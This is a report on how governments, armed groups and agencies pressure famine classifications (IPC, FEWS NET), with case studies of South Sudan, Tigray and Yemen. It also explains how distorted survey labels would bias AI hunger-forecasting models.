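# Protecting AI Crisis Forecasts from Political Pressure

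## How famine is classified and where AI forecasts come in

A famine finding is a technical judgement that hunger in a particular place has passed fixed limits for lack of food, child malnutrition and deaths. Two bodies produce most of the judgements that governments and aid agencies rely on. The Integrated Food Security Phase Classification (IPC) is a partnership of UN agencies, charities and regional bodies that maintains a five-phase scale of hunger. The Famine Early Warning Systems Network (FEWS NET) is a US-funded service that forecasts hunger using the same scale. Their findings tend to bring aid money and blame, which gives governments, armed groups and donors reasons to want a different answer. Researchers and agencies have also built AI models that forecast the same crises, often from the same data. Some of these forecasts now trigger the release of aid, so anyone with a reason to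 distort a famine finding has much the same reason to distort a forecast.

The US Agency for International Development founded FEWS NET, the older of the two, in 1985, after famines in East and West Africa, to pay experts to collect and analyse data on places at risk, according to NPR's *A declaration of famine is rare* (2025). There was still no common measure of severity, so donors and agencies working on the same crisis could describe it in incompatible terms. Tim Hoffine of FEWS NET told NPR that donors "wanted a single estimate of need". In 2004, during a food emergency in Somalia, analysts in the Somalia food security unit of the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO) devised the IPC scale. In an early edition of the IPC manual, available from FAO, the unit credits two FEWS NET staff with a direct part in the work. The 2012 edition turned the local scheme into a global one, according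 to IPC's *Technical Manual Version 3.1* (2021). More than 30 countries use it, according to IPC (2024), and a similar tool called the Cadre Harmonisé covers West Africa and the Sahel.

### The five phases and the famine thresholds

Analysts use the scale to sort households into five phases and then to rate whole areas. The table's household descriptions follow FEWS NET's *What is the IPC?*, and its figures come from the manual.

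| Phase | Condition of households | Young children acutely malnourished, by weight-for-height | Deaths per 10,000 people a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. None/Minimal | Meet food and other essential needs without unusual measures | Under 5% | Under 0.5 |
| 2. Stressed | Eat just enough but cannot afford some other essentials | 5–9.9% | Under 0.5 |
| 3. Crisis | Go short of food, or avoid it only by using up what they live from | 10–14.9% | 0.5–0.99 |
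| 4. Emergency | Go very short of food, or avoid it only by extreme measures | 15–29.9% | 1–1.99 |
| 5. Catastrophe/Famine | Have an extreme lack of food after trying everything | 30% or more | 2 or more |

The double name in the last row matters. A household can be in Catastrophe, but only an area can be in Famine.

An area is rated by the worst phase that at least 20 percent of its people have reached, including people in still worse phases. An invented district of 100,000 people might have 45 percent in Phase 1, 34 percent in Phase 2, 13 percent in Phase 3, 6 percent in Phase 4 and 2 percent in Phase 5. The last three groups total 21 percent, so the district is in Crisis (Phase 3). If 2,000 people were moved from Phase 3 to Phase 2, the map would show the district as Stressed (Phase 2), although the 2,000 people in Phase 5 would still have almost nothing to eat. The rule is simple to apply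 and makes countries easy to compare, but near the 20 percent line a small change to an estimate, honest or not, can change the rating.

For Famine, the 20 percent rule is only one of three conditions:

- at least 20 percent of households have an extreme lack of food;
- at least 30 percent of young children are acutely malnourished;
- at least 2 people in every 10,000 die each day from starvation, or from malnutrition and disease together.

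The famine threshold for deaths is 2 a day per 10,000 people, a rate that would kill about 7 percent of a population in a year. Analysts leave out deaths from injuries, so people killed by shelling do not count. They estimate the rate by surveying families about the deaths they remember, ideally over a period of about 90 days. If the surveyed households hold 3,000 people, 54 deaths in 90 days would meet the threshold. If the overall rate falls short, analysts can instead use a threshold of 4 deaths a day per 10,000 children under five, provided that the margin of error around the overall rate still includes 2.

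There are two ways to measure acute malnutrition in children. Weight-for-height compares a child's weight with that of a reference population of the same height. Children count as acutely malnourished if they are more than two standard deviations below the reference or have oedema, the swelling that severe malnutrition causes. The quicker method is to measure mid-upper arm circumference (MUAC) with a tape, using a cut-off of 125 millimetres. IPC (2020) accepts arm measurement only where reliable weight-for-height data are missing. The two methods do not identify the same children, so the famine threshold is 30 percent of children by weight-for-height but 15 percent by arm measurement.

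Under the 2021 manual, arm measurements can ordinarily support only the weaker of two grades of famine finding. IPC called this grade "Famine Likely" until 2022, when it changed the name to Famine "with reasonable evidence". It requires clear evidence that an area has passed two of the three thresholds, and a judgement from the wider evidence that it has probably passed the third. Famine "with solid evidence" requires clear evidence on all three. Both grades describe the same severity and differ in how much analysts have been able to measure.

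Because all three conditions have to hold, a place can be in a terrible state without being classified as in Famine. In October 2026 child malnutrition in two camps in South Darfur, Sudan, was already above the famine threshold, according to *War and El Niño-driven drought deplete food stocks*, a release from the International Rescue Committee, an aid agency. The IPC alert at the time was still for a growing risk of famine. The classification also doesn't depend on the total number of people starving. World Peace Foundation's *Contemporary Famines and Near-Famines* (2025) lists 80,000 people in Phase 5 for South Sudan in early 2017, when the reviewers found Famine in two counties. It lists 214,000 for Somalia in 2022, but the designation there was "Risk of Famine".

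A projection rates a coming period under the scenario that analysts think most likely, while a "risk of famine" statement describes a worse scenario that still has a realistic chance of happening. A risk-of-famine statement is not a classification and has no population estimate. Analysts identified such a risk in four countries or territories at some point in 2026, including Somalia, South Sudan and Sudan, according to Food Security Portal (2026). IPC's *SOMALIA* (2026) reported that the risk was receding by November for displaced people around Baidoa in Somalia.

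### From a household survey to a published finding

IPC collects no data of its own. It relies on aid agencies, ministries and UN bodies, which send teams to visit households, ask what people have eaten and who has died, and weigh and measure the children. To earn the top reliability grade, a standard survey must date from the current season and cover at least 25 clusters (groups of neighbouring households, chosen by chance). A survey with five clusters and 90 observations can earn a lower grade. Where teams cannot travel, agencies can use phone surveys and satellites, as UNICEF USA explains. A phone survey earns the top grade only if more than three quarters of households own a working phone, a condition that is hard to meet in a besieged town.

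The results go to the country's working group, which is made up of technical staff from ministries, UN agencies, charities and universities. The government hosts and chairs the group where feasible, with a co-chair from another organisation in the IPC partnership. In a workshop that typically lasts a week, a somewhat larger team of analysts reviews the surveys alongside food prices, harvests, rainfall and reports of fighting. They grade each piece of evidence, then agree on a phase for each area and the number of people in each phase. They work by consensus, which makes the result easier for everyone to accept but also gives every organisation in the room some power to delay it. The cycle usually takes one to three months, excluding the initial planning.

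For most ratings, little remains after that except publication. The group should preferably publish within 15 days of finishing. If it needs longer to arrange an official release, preliminary results should go on the IPC website within 21 days, with a notice that the official version is pending.

If the working group concludes that an area is in Famine, it must wait for a famine review. A review can also start because the members cannot agree about a possible famine, because IPC's central staff are worried, or because a partner organisation formally requests one. Experts who took no part in the analysis first check the file and list any problems. The Famine Review Committee, made up of four to six independent specialists in food security, nutrition and mortality, then debates the evidence on all three outcomes and decides whether a Famine classification is plausible. A review usually takes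 two to three weeks, according to FEWS NET's *The Famine Review Process and Famine Review Committee (FRC)*. The committee sends its conclusions to the working group, IPC's steering committee and the national government. The working group can then adjust its analysis, and IPC publishes the committee's report alongside the country report. The reviewers' identities are public, and *A Brief History of Famine Declaration, and a Perspective on Gaza* (Santana, 2025) names those who took part in the Gaza review of August 2025.

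In that review, the committee confirmed famine in Gaza governorate. Conditions in North Gaza were probably as bad or worse, but analysts lacked the data to classify the area, according to Food Security Portal (2025). A party can therefore prevent a famine finding in a district by keeping survey teams out.

IPC uses "declare" only for the formal statements that governments and international agencies make based on a famine classification, not for the classification itself. The press rarely observes this distinction, and NPR and Santana both describe IPC or its committee as declaring famine. The distinction has practical consequences, because a classification stands even if a government refuses to declare a famine, but it does not oblige anyone to send food.

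Unlike the IPC, FEWS NET has its own analysts produce the ratings, without needing a working group to agree. They publish maps of current conditions and of two projection periods covering eight months. The ratings are "IPC-compatible", meaning they follow key IPC rules but not the rule of consensus. FEWS NET says an organisation might choose to work this way because of timing, urgency and the need for independence. The host government takes no part in the analysis, so it cannot stall it from inside. However, FEWS NET depends on a single government, the United States, for its funding. It also sits on the IPC's steering committee, and it cannot publish a Famine classification on its own because the Famine Review Committee must examine that too.

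### What an AI forecast is

In this report, an AI forecast is a prediction of hunger or another crisis that a statistical or machine-learning model computes. The model uses information available at the time of the forecast, such as rainfall, satellite readings of how green the fields are, food prices, counts of violent incidents, earlier hunger ratings and sometimes the text of news reports. It produces a number for a place and a date, such as the share of people who will be in Phase 3 or worse, or the probability that a district will enter Crisis. The horizon is the time between the day of the forecast and the date it refers to, often weeks or months.

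To build such a model, developers need past cases with known outcomes. The recorded outcome, called the label, may be an old IPC rating or a survey's estimate of how many households were short of food. The model is a function *f* that takes the inputs *x* for an area at time *t* and returns an estimate of the label *y* at time *t + h*, where *h* is the horizon. Developers train the model by adjusting *f* until its estimates are close to the labels for past years. They then test it on cases they held back, usually measuring accuracy by how close its estimates are to the labels. A general-purpose language model prompted to forecast a food crisis may skip this training, but anyone checking its accuracy still has to compare its forecasts with recorded outcomes.

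Forecasting models use the surveys and ratings as inputs, as training labels and as the standard of accuracy. If a government has for years persuaded its working group to report figures three points below the truth, the model that scores best in testing will be the one that predicts the lowered figures, and the problem will not show in its score. Where no survey took place, there is no label, so developers have to train on data from other places and hope that the same patterns hold. Rainfall measured by satellite offers some independence, since ministries cannot alter it. But rainfall is only an indirect indicator of hunger, and developers have to learn how the two are related from places where people have measured both.

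Those measurements are getting scarcer. *When crises disappear from view* (2026), an article by Jean-Martin Bauer and Steven Were Omamo for the International Food Policy Research Institute, reports that funding cuts and shrinking survey coverage have opened large gaps in Somalia, Nigeria and other countries. Bauer and Omamo write that AI and remote sensing can help fill gaps but can't replace regular data from the ground. The shortage makes it more tempting to rely on forecasts and also makes them harder to check.

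### Who wants which answer

*The Politics of Information and Analysis in Famines and Extreme Emergencies*, by Maxwell and Hailey, gives the fullest account of the motives, drawing on case studies of Somalia, South Sudan, northeastern Nigeria, Yemen, Ethiopia and Kenya. Host governments have the clearest reason to want a low number, because a famine on their territory means that they failed to provide the most basic protection. They may also believe that only a sovereign state has the right to declare one. As evidence that governments have long played down hunger, Maxwell and Hailey cite historians on the concealment of China's famine of 1958 to 1962 and on North Korea in the 1990s, and a study which found that successive ruling parties in India avoided even the word "starvation". But a government that expects to control the distribution of aid may want a high number, because it brings in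 food and foreign money.

Armed groups that hold territory have similar incentives. Al Shabaab in Somalia and Ansar Allah (the Houthis) in Yemen were as reluctant as any government to admit mass hunger under their rule. They too can gain from aid that passes through their checkpoints. A force besieging an area has a further reason to deny a famine there, because a famine finding would implicate the siege.

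Donors' motives are more mixed. They may have political aims in a country, and a famine after years of expensive relief makes that money look badly spent. A famine finding also creates pressure to spend more. Maxwell and Hailey note that in 2017 the US Congress voted an extra $990 million because four countries (Yemen, Nigeria, South Sudan and Somalia) were in danger of famine, although foreign aid budgets were under heavy pressure. A lower phase would therefore help anyone who wants to hold spending down or protect an ally from blame, while a higher one would help an official trying to get a relief budget approved.

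Aid agencies, which collect much of the data, also have a stake in what it shows. A famine is the most visible sign that the response has failed, and Maxwell and Hailey describe agencies as reluctant to use the word. Agencies also need the host government's permission to work, and bad news helps them raise money. The International Rescue Committee's release on South Darfur asked donors for more funding alongside its malnutrition figures. The request doesn't imply that the figures are wrong, but it makes seeing the survey behind them more important.

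Political pressure is an attempt by an interested party to change, delay or suppress a finding for reasons other than the evidence. Many disagreements about famine involve no such pressure. IPC's manual describes contradictory evidence as common and notes that working groups sometimes fail to agree. Household answers about food can point to Phase 3 while child malnutrition points to Phase 4, and competent analysts will differ over which to trust. Some of the rules are also unsettled. For example, the manual explains that IPC had to choose its own parameters for arm measurement because specialists had not reached agreement.

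A party's actions are better evidence of why it objects than its press statements. Someone with a scientific objection can usually name the survey or assumption at fault, will let others see the data, and would raise the same objection if the error ran the other way. It is hard to give a scientific reason for refusing travel permits to survey teams, or for withholding a finished report without a technical explanation. Many cases mix scientific and political motives. A government can raise a sound point about sampling for political reasons, and analysts still have to answer it.

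## South Sudan 2020 and Ethiopia 2021: governments refuse to endorse a finding

IPC published an analysis of South Sudan in December 2020 and one of Ethiopia in June 2021, each after the national government had rejected it. Government staff had taken part in both analyses. Both governments made some fair criticisms of the data, but they also made claims that the evidence contradicts. South Sudan continued to host IPC analyses afterwards, but Ethiopia did not.

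### How South Sudan's working group failed to agree

South Sudan's government and the other members of the working group had fought over high ratings for years. *Independent Review of the IPC South Sudan* (Buchanan-Smith, Cocking and Sharp, 2021) lists a 2016 analysis that the government would not endorse and one from mid-2018 that it would not release. The government wasn't behind every dispute. In 2017 FEWS NET and other members disagreed over whether five counties were heading for Phase 3 or Phase 4, and two analyses came out. Members wrote "Rules of Engagement" in early 2019, but nobody had the power to enforce them.

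Large armed forces attacked the western side of Pibor, a county of cattle herders in eastern South Sudan, in February and March 2020 and again in June and July. They burned about 39,000 homes and drove off most of the cattle, and a record flood then ruined most of what families had planted since, according to the IPC Famine Review Committee's *Conclusions and Recommendations for Pibor County* (2020).

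The national workshop opened on 26 October, online because of Covid-19, with up to 100 people trying to join over a weak connection. A senior agriculture ministry official chaired it, with a co-chair from the World Food Programme (WFP), the UN's food aid agency. After three weeks the group had agreed on 73 of the country's 79 counties. For the other six, including Pibor, members could not agree on how many people were in Phase 5. The group had sent most of these analyses back to the state-level teams, which included local government officers and national charities, but the teams had not changed their conclusions.

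On 17 November the chair asked the IPC's central staff for a quality review. The reviewers soon found that some indicators for Pibor were past the famine thresholds. This finding automatically brought in the Famine Review Committee.

### What the committee had to go on

The best evidence was on food. In October WFP had surveyed 91 households in 18 villages, all in the four western payams (sub-districts) of the county. On the household hunger scale, a short set of questions about going without food, 33 percent gave answers severe enough for Phase 5. The committee then set aside households whose other answers did not fit such extreme hunger, which left 23 percent, above the 20 percent needed for Famine. It called this estimate conservative because the check removed false alarms without adding starving households that the scale had missed. But 23 percent of 91 is only 21 households, and even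 a perfectly random sample of 91 has a margin of error of about nine points either way.

To compare malnutrition with the famine threshold, the committee had to convert rates based on arm measurement into weight-for-height rates. In the October survey, 17 percent of children were acutely malnourished by arm measurement. During the review, the committee received results from a vaccination campaign whose staff had screened children in three of the payams, where the rate was 21.4 percent. In three earlier Pibor surveys, weight-for-height rates were 7 to 15 points higher than arm-measurement rates, and 10 points higher on average. Adding 10 points to 21.4 gives 31.4, just over the famine threshold of 30. The committee wrote that even the most conservative estimates would probably pass, but that goes too far, because adding 7 points to 21.4 gives 28.4 and adding 10 to the October survey's 17 gives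 27, both below 30. Without conversion, both rates do pass the 15 percent threshold for arm measurement in IPC's 2021 manual.

The committee had almost no data on deaths, because nobody had done a mortality survey and high water made it impossible to count graves. Local officials had told the press of 13 hunger deaths in Pibor and 37 in the Maruwa Hills, but these numbers cannot be turned into a rate. Given the hunger, measles, malaria and low vaccination coverage, the committee thought it plausible that the death rate among young children had passed the famine threshold.

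It therefore classified the west, home to about 164,000 people, as "Famine Likely", the weaker grade of famine finding, through July 2021. It left the east unclassified for lack of data but issued a risk-of-famine statement for two payams. The working group had rated the whole county Phase 4. FEWS NET also found Famine Likely and repeated the finding in *Humanitarian response to Famine Likely (IPC Phase 5) in Pibor remains inadequate* (2021).

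### Two versions of one analysis

The committee presented its findings to the working group on 2 December. FAO's country office tried to broker a single report, which would have meant departing from the committee's findings. IPC's steering committee decided to publish the reviews, which went online on 11 December. The next day the agriculture ministry's undersecretary denounced the release because the government had not consented. On 18 December, after the chair had met some members of the working group, the government issued its own national analysis, which most members had not endorsed. Buchanan-Smith and colleagues found that the group had only 15 minutes to discuss it. Four days after the government's release, IPC published a consolidated version alongside it, with the same ratings for the 73 agreed counties and the reviewers' figures for the other six.

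| People in Phase 5 | Government's version | IPC's consolidated version |
|---|---|---|
| October–November 2020 | 24,000 | 92,000 |
| December 2020–March 2021 (projection) | 11,000 | 105,000 |
| April–July 2021 (projection) | 31,000 | Over 100,000 |

The two sides disagreed almost entirely about the most severe end of the scale. Both versions put about 6.3 million people in Phase 3 or worse in late 2020, with the government's total slightly higher. Choosing one version over the other would barely have changed a model trained on national figures for Phase 3 or worse, but it would have reversed what a model trained to recognise famine learned about Pibor.

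### South Sudan's objections

John Pangech, who chaired the government-led food security committee, told Devex that the famine reviewers did not know the context and that their report lacked "substance" (*In South Sudan, the politicization of famine may hinder a response*). But the state-level teams did know the context, as did Peter Golu, the head of local government in Lekuangole, one of the western payams. The teams had stood by their figures, and Golu told Devex that he was watching children die of hunger and asked why the government was denying it.

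Some government analysts also argued that conflict was not a significant factor, even though 39,000 homes had been burned. In the October survey, 31 percent of households named insecurity and raiding as a major shock, second only to high food prices. IPC later concluded that its analysts had given violence too little weight. Its 2024 guidance cites South Sudan in 2020 as a case where this mistake kept it from warning early enough, according to a Reuters investigation by Masri, Nelson and colleagues (2024), *An elaborate global system exists to prevent famine. It's failing*.

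The objections to the malnutrition data were better. The working group had not seen the vaccination campaign's results when it did its analysis, and the government had not approved their use. Under Covid-19 rules, some mothers had measured their own children's arms while survey staff watched from several metres away. UNICEF's office in Juba, the capital, also challenged the nutrition analysis, although UNICEF headquarters did not. A competent analyst could therefore have doubted that Pibor was past the malnutrition threshold. But those doubts don't explain why the number of people in Phase 5 should halve by March, even though the lean season in the Pibor lowlands begins in January.

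The government also objected to who was publishing the finding. The head of the statistics bureau, Isaiah Chol Aruai, warned that a unilateral release would violate the country's sovereignty, an objection unrelated to how many people were starving. The government came closer to giving a motive when it said, in a statement in Associated Press' *New report says part of South Sudan is in 'likely famine'* (2020), that any famine would be a "testament of failure by both parties", meaning the government and the aid agencies.

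Later evidence supported the committee's finding but did not settle the matter. Some analysts still doubted the finding because they saw no famine around the turn of the year. In *Famine Likely (IPC Phase 5) in Pibor* (2021), FEWS NET took reports of hunger-related deaths as a sign that the finding still held. The *GRFC 2025 September Update* (2025), a supplement to the Global Report on Food Crises, lists South Sudan in 2020 among the confirmed famines, which is firmer than the committee's own wording.

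### What the ODI review found

In February 2021 the agriculture ministry asked for help with an independent technical review. IPC's three funders, the United States, Britain and the European Union, commissioned one from ODI, a London think tank. Their heads of mission in Juba had already publicly urged the government to accept the full extent of the crisis, so the review's funders had taken a side. The reviewers interviewed more than 70 people and listened to recordings of the workshop, but did not reassess the hunger data.

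Buchanan-Smith and colleagues concluded that real technical disagreement and politics had both played a part. Participants said the chair was controlling, used abusive language and threatened members, and the recordings confirmed this. Some said that discussion of Phase 5 was cut short because it did not fit the story of a country at peace. Agreement on the other 73 counties was also weaker than it looked, because some participants thought certain ratings were too low but kept quiet so they could concentrate on the six. If they were right, pressure over Pibor also lowered ratings that nobody publicly disputed.

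The reviewers also criticised the international side. WFP prioritised technical standards, while FAO's Juba office prioritised its relationship with the government, and agencies contradicted one another in public. IPC's central staff both ran the discussion and checked its quality, so their representative ended up arguing with the chair. The reviewers saw a flaw in IPC's design behind these problems. IPC promises donors an independent analysis and governments ownership of the process, but it had no procedure for when those promises conflict.

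For the 2021 round they recommended:

- keeping data collection separate from analysis;
- giving the jobs of chairing, facilitating and checking quality to different people;
- appointing two senior outsiders to oversee the process;
- giving participants a confidential way to report concerns;
- agreeing the timetable for any quality review before it starts.

For the longer term, the reviewers proposed a two-year trial of a changed model. The chair would move from the agriculture ministry to a more senior co-ordinating office, paired with the UN's top humanitarian official in the country. Observers from IPC and its funders would attend the whole analysis. Two members, or the two observers, could report that someone had crossed a "red line", such as withholding data or shutting people out of the discussion, and IPC could ultimately stop the process and assess hunger by other means. The case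 for a more senior chair is that politicians would bargain among themselves and leave the technicians alone. But the reviewers suggested the president's office as one possible home for the chair, which could bring the analysis closer to the people with most to lose from it.

### The Tigray analysis

The ODI reviewers warned that similar breakdowns were likely wherever a government was a party to the conflict, and gave Ethiopia as an example. Since November 2020, federal troops there had been fighting the Tigray People's Liberation Front (TPLF), the former ruling party of the northern region of Tigray. In May 2021, 40 analysts from 12 agencies and from the federal and regional governments assessed Tigray and neighbouring zones. They estimated that 5.5 million people were in Phase 3 or worse. Of these, 353,000 were in Phase 5, the most in any country since Somalia's famine of 2011, according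 to IPC's *5.5 Million People in Tigray and Neighbouring Zones of Afar and Amhara* (2021).

None of the areas reached the 20 percent needed for Famine. The analysts divided Tigray into eight groups of districts and estimated that 10 percent of people were in Phase 5 in three groups, 5 percent in two, and none in the rest. The total number of people in Phase 5 is based on these rounded shares, so it is less exact than it looks. Changing the largest group's share from 10 to 5 percent would have cut the total by about 72,000.

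Some UN officials did not keep to the distinction. The UN's aid chief, Mark Lowcock, said on the day of publication that "there is famine now in Tigray", as quoted in The Algemeiner's *About 350,000 People in Ethiopia's Tigray in Famine* (2021). A UNICEF spokesman, James Elder, acknowledged that the figure did not meet the threshold for a formal declaration but asked people not to "play with terminology when people are dying", according to UNICEF USA's *UN Report*. In July, the Famine Review Committee gave Tigray the designation "Risk of Famine", according to the World Peace Foundation.

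The analysts relied mainly on a telephone survey and on interviews in which people who had just fled described conditions in the places they had left. IPC admitted that neither was a proper random sample of the region. The phone survey tended to miss people without a working phone, who were probably worse off, but a fasting period just before the survey may have made hunger look worse than it was. In the two worst-hit groups of districts, 25 and 44 percent of households reported very severe hunger on the scale used in Pibor, yet the analysts put only 10 percent in Phase 5. These numbers are not evidence that the analysts inflated the Phase 5 figure.

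### Ethiopia's objections

Mitiku Kassa, the head of Ethiopia's disaster committee, told reporters "We don't have any food shortage" (Paravicini and Nichols, 2021, *Some 350,000 people in Ethiopia's Tigray in famine*). He said that more than 90 percent of people had received aid and that the TPLF was attacking aid convoys. He was right that a declaration of famine would be incorrect, at least by the IPC's own classification, but the evidence contradicts his claims about food and aid. The war had destroyed about 90 percent of the 2020 harvest, and 87 percent of households in Tigray had no food stocks or would run out by the end of May. Aid reached 4.65 million people in Tigray in March but only 3.4 million in April, out of about 5.8 million in the areas analysed, and rations covered about two thirds of recipients' energy needs. If convoys were being attacked as he said, that would be a reason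 to expect more hunger.

A senior Ethiopian diplomat, speaking anonymously, questioned the survey methods and complained of poor transparency and too little consultation. The criticism of the methods was fair, but fighting and restrictions on movement had ruled out better methods. The complaint about consultation is weaker, because federal and regional government staff were among the 40 analysts, and IPC described the result as their technical consensus. The government seems to have meant that its experts' agreement did not amount to government permission to publish. A senior official later told Masri and colleagues that the government had seen the publication as "unilateral and unauthorized".

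IPC published the report on 10 June, 15 days after the workshop ended. In a note on the first page, IPC stated that the report was a global IPC product based on the Ethiopian analysis team's conclusions, and that the government had not endorsed it.

### What publishing cost

Masri and colleagues report that Ethiopia later expelled seven senior UN officials and blocked IPC's access to the country. They link the Tigray analysis to the government's decision to stop working with IPC, but do not show that it caused the expulsions. IPC had done no further analysis in Ethiopia by December 2024, when the official said that talks to repair relations had recently begun.

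The analyses do not appear to have resumed by late 2026. The 2026 edition of the Global Report on Food Crises excluded Ethiopia because it lacked data that met the report's standards, which include agreement among the agencies, according to Eastleigh Voice's *Ethiopia excluded from global food crisis report despite ongoing humanitarian food needs*. Ethiopia was one of 18 countries and territories left out for such reasons, partly because permission to collect or share data was hard to get, according to the report. The year's global total of 266 million people in Phase 3 or worse was lower mainly because it covered fewer countries, according to FAO and WFP's *Global Report on Food Crises 2026* (2026).

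War has resumed in Tigray during a drought, Burbridge (2026) reports in *Tigray Faces a Double Catastrophe*. FEWS NET still covers Ethiopia because it doesn't need officials there to agree. It expects parts of Tigray, Amhara and Afar to reach Phase 4 in early 2027, according to allAfrica's *Drought, Conflict Threaten Emergency-Level Food Insecurity in Tigray, Amhara, Afar* (2026). But there are no newer IPC ratings from Ethiopia for training forecasting models.

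The damage was smaller in South Sudan. Aid groups feared reprisals, and two told Devex they had dropped plans to publicise the finding. Donors and large agencies believed the long argument had delayed the response. Still, the Famine Likely rating brought in money, including €33 million from the EU's humanitarian office and £10 million from Britain. IPC analyses also continued. One in June 2025 found two South Sudanese counties at risk of famine, and a year later analysts were still classifying people there in Phase 5, according to FSNWG (2026), a regional food security working group.

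The difference probably has more to do with the two governments than with anything IPC did. South Sudan's government depended heavily on donors, had published its own version and had asked for a review. Ethiopia's government was at war with the leaders of the region being analyzed, and a finding of mass starvation there reflected badly on how it was fighting. Jeremy Konyndyk, a former head of US disaster relief, told Reuters that letting governments lead the analysis gives "a veto to any belligerent party". IPC overrode that veto in both countries, but it could not make Ethiopia take part in the next analysis.

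Holding back the Tigray report might not have preserved IPC's access either. Reuters obtained the estimate of 350,000 from an internal UN document the day before publication, and the government was already disputing it.

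## Yemen 2019 to 2023: authorities block hunger data, then inflate it

In Yemen, the pressure was mostly to raise hunger figures, whereas governments in South Sudan and Ethiopia fought findings they considered too high. The Houthis seized the capital, Sana'a, in 2014 and hold the north and west, where most Yemenis live. The internationally recognised government runs the south and east from Aden. A high hunger figure can suit the Houthis because it brings in aid and they blame the hunger on their enemies' blockade.

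### Control of the surveys

Disputes over Yemen's hunger data began before 2019. *A Data Case Study*, a critical history from the Yemeni think tank Sana'Center, reports that during the 2018 analysis, food security specialists wanted a famine finding based on food data alone, while nutrition specialists objected that the malnutrition data did not support one. After a famine review, the working group concluded that there was no famine, but it still put about 63,500 people in Phase 5, in 45 districts that assessors could not enter and had studied remotely.

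In 2019 the Houthi authorities blocked all data collection in their areas, and IPC never finished that year's analysis. In a smaller exercise that July, analysts could include only 29 of the 45 districts and found no evidence of Phase 5 in any of them. Because the other 16 districts stayed closed, nobody could tell whether the 2018 figure had been wrong or the extra food aid had worked.

When the authorities did allow surveys, they kept control of them. Each questionnaire needed approval from Houthi officials, who regularly interfered with the questions. Officials had a say in who joined the survey teams, and they often collected the data themselves with no independent monitor present. They banned taking raw data out of Yemen, so outside experts who joined the 2020 analysis remotely saw only summary tables. In early 2020, officials allowed a malnutrition survey, then refused to show the data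 to UN agencies or the working group.

UN leaders also put upward pressure on hunger estimates. In November 2020, Secretary-General António Guterres said Yemen was in "imminent danger of the worst famine the world has seen for decades". Less than two weeks later, the IPC published an analysis that found no famine and did not project one. Guterres was appealing for money, and such appeals add to donors' general suspicion that hunger numbers are inflated.

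### Old data behind the 2021 projection

The IPC's first analysis of 2020 covered only 133 of Yemen's 333 districts, according to ACAPS, a non-profit that analyses humanitarian crises. The December analysis covered the whole country. It put 13.5 million people in Phase 3 or worse, including about 16,500 in Phase 5, and projected that the numbers would rise in the first half of 2021.

The data behind the projection were seven months old. Analysts normally start a projection from a recent measurement and adjust it for what they expect to change. Here, they had extrapolated even the "current" rating for October to December from spring data. The projection started from that rating and ended more than a year after the data were collected. The number of people receiving WFP food also fell from 12.8 million in January 2020 to 7.9 million a year later. Analysts could allow for the cuts, but they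 had not observed how families coped with them.

They also combined data from different dates. The main cereal harvest in Yemen's highlands runs from October to December. If surveyors visit one district in July and an equally poor one in November, the first will probably look hungrier, and in a projection based on both surveys, this seasonal difference will look like a difference between the districts. IPC's rules allow older data from a similar season, but only if little has changed since.

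It isn't possible to say whether this made the 2021 projection too high or too low. One analyst who took part told the Sana'a Center that the data were "quite insufficient" to support the Phase 4 and 5 figures. The center still treats the fall in the number of people in Phase 4, from 6.8 million in 2017 to 3.6 million in 2020, as a sign that food security was improving, but if the data were as poor as it argues, they are also weak evidence of improvement.

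The December 2020 rating has the wrong date to serve as a label for that autumn. A developer who pairs it with rainfall and food prices from those months trains an AI model to connect that season's conditions with hunger from a different season.

### Coached answers in 2022

For the 2022 analysis, WFP hired a contractor to collect food data in Houthi-held areas. Houthi officials went along on most field visits but did not let UN agencies or international charities join, according to the Sana'a Center's *Flawed Data Continues to Plague Humanitarian Response in Yemen*. Officials also visited a training session and told the interviewers to show how bad the situation was, adding that "it is the fault of the blockade and the war". Interviewers in Sana'a city said they were told not to record any annual income above 50,000 rials (about $85), and analysts discarded the income data.

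The first results put almost all of Houthi-held Yemen in Phase 4 and projected famine in some places, including Abs district in the northwest. The working group could not check the raw food data, which was on a server that only WFP and the Houthis' aid council could access. Some members proposed raising ratings in some districts and lowering them in others to hide the obvious problems. According to a source involved, this led members to ask for a famine review.

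Before the review, the working group had estimated that 10 percent of people in Abs were in IPC Phase 5, while the household hunger scale alone gave 25.1 percent. The IPC Famine Review Committee's *Famine Review of the IPC Acute Food Insecurity and Acute Malnutrition Analyses* (2022) explains that the reviewers preferred the lower figure because the survey did not match what agencies knew about the district. Only 14 percent of respondents reported receiving food aid, but delivery records indicated that 87 percent of residents had received it. Displaced people made up 18 percent of the sample but an estimated 68 percent of the population.

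A skewed sample like this can create an apparent famine. Suppose, hypothetically, that 28 percent of households without aid and 8 percent of those with aid were in extreme hunger. A survey in which 14 percent of households had aid would give a rate of 25 percent, above the 20 percent needed for Famine. If 87 percent of the population had aid, the true rate would be 11 percent. The committee thought the survey had probably reached too many households without aid. But families may also have hidden the aid they got, or the food may never have reached them, in which case the hunger was real.

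In two districts of the port city of Hudaydah, people reported extremely severe hunger when asked about it directly, but their answers about what they had eaten indicated a less severe situation. The committee raised the possibility of "coaching" and accepted the working group's lower estimates to balance possible faults in the data. Those estimates may have been more accurate, but nobody who wasn't involved could reproduce the adjustment. A model trained on them would learn from doubtful answers that had been lowered by an unrecorded correction.

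The data on deaths also counted against famine. A separate survey found 0.4 deaths per 10,000 people a day in Abs, a fifth of the famine threshold, although 25.2 percent of young children were acutely malnourished. The committee considered the death rate plausible, partly because Yemen's population is so young, but asked for more work on whether surveys were missing deaths.

The analysts had no survey data for two frontline districts, Midi and Haradh, and had copied the ratings from Abs. The committee rejected this and told the working group to leave both districts unclassified. Population estimates for the districts ranged from a few thousand people to 150,000, and some informants said almost all the civilians had fled.

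The Sana'a Center took the review as proof that the data weren't credible. The committee itself was less critical, calling the ratings for Abs and Hudaydah "broadly plausible", though it found no body of evidence for famine anywhere it looked. The published analysis still projected that the number of people in Phase 5 would rise from 31,000 to 161,000 in the second half of 2022, according to UNICEF USA's *Yemen*.

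### The 2023 analysis and the Houthis' denial

Four sources told Masri and colleagues at Reuters that in 2023 the Houthis tried to exaggerate the crisis to attract aid. Three WFP staff said the Houthis' aid council had handpicked people to survey households' access to food. A member of the IPC working group said the Houthis then used the data to press for emergency ratings in many urban areas where people had access to food and markets. The member also said Houthi officers threatened people in the group with consequences if they didn't rate areas as the Houthis wanted.

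A global IPC team reviewed the data and found that the figures overstated hunger, according to three IPC sources. IPC decided not to publish the Houthi-led analysis. It also withheld its own evaluation because of security concerns.

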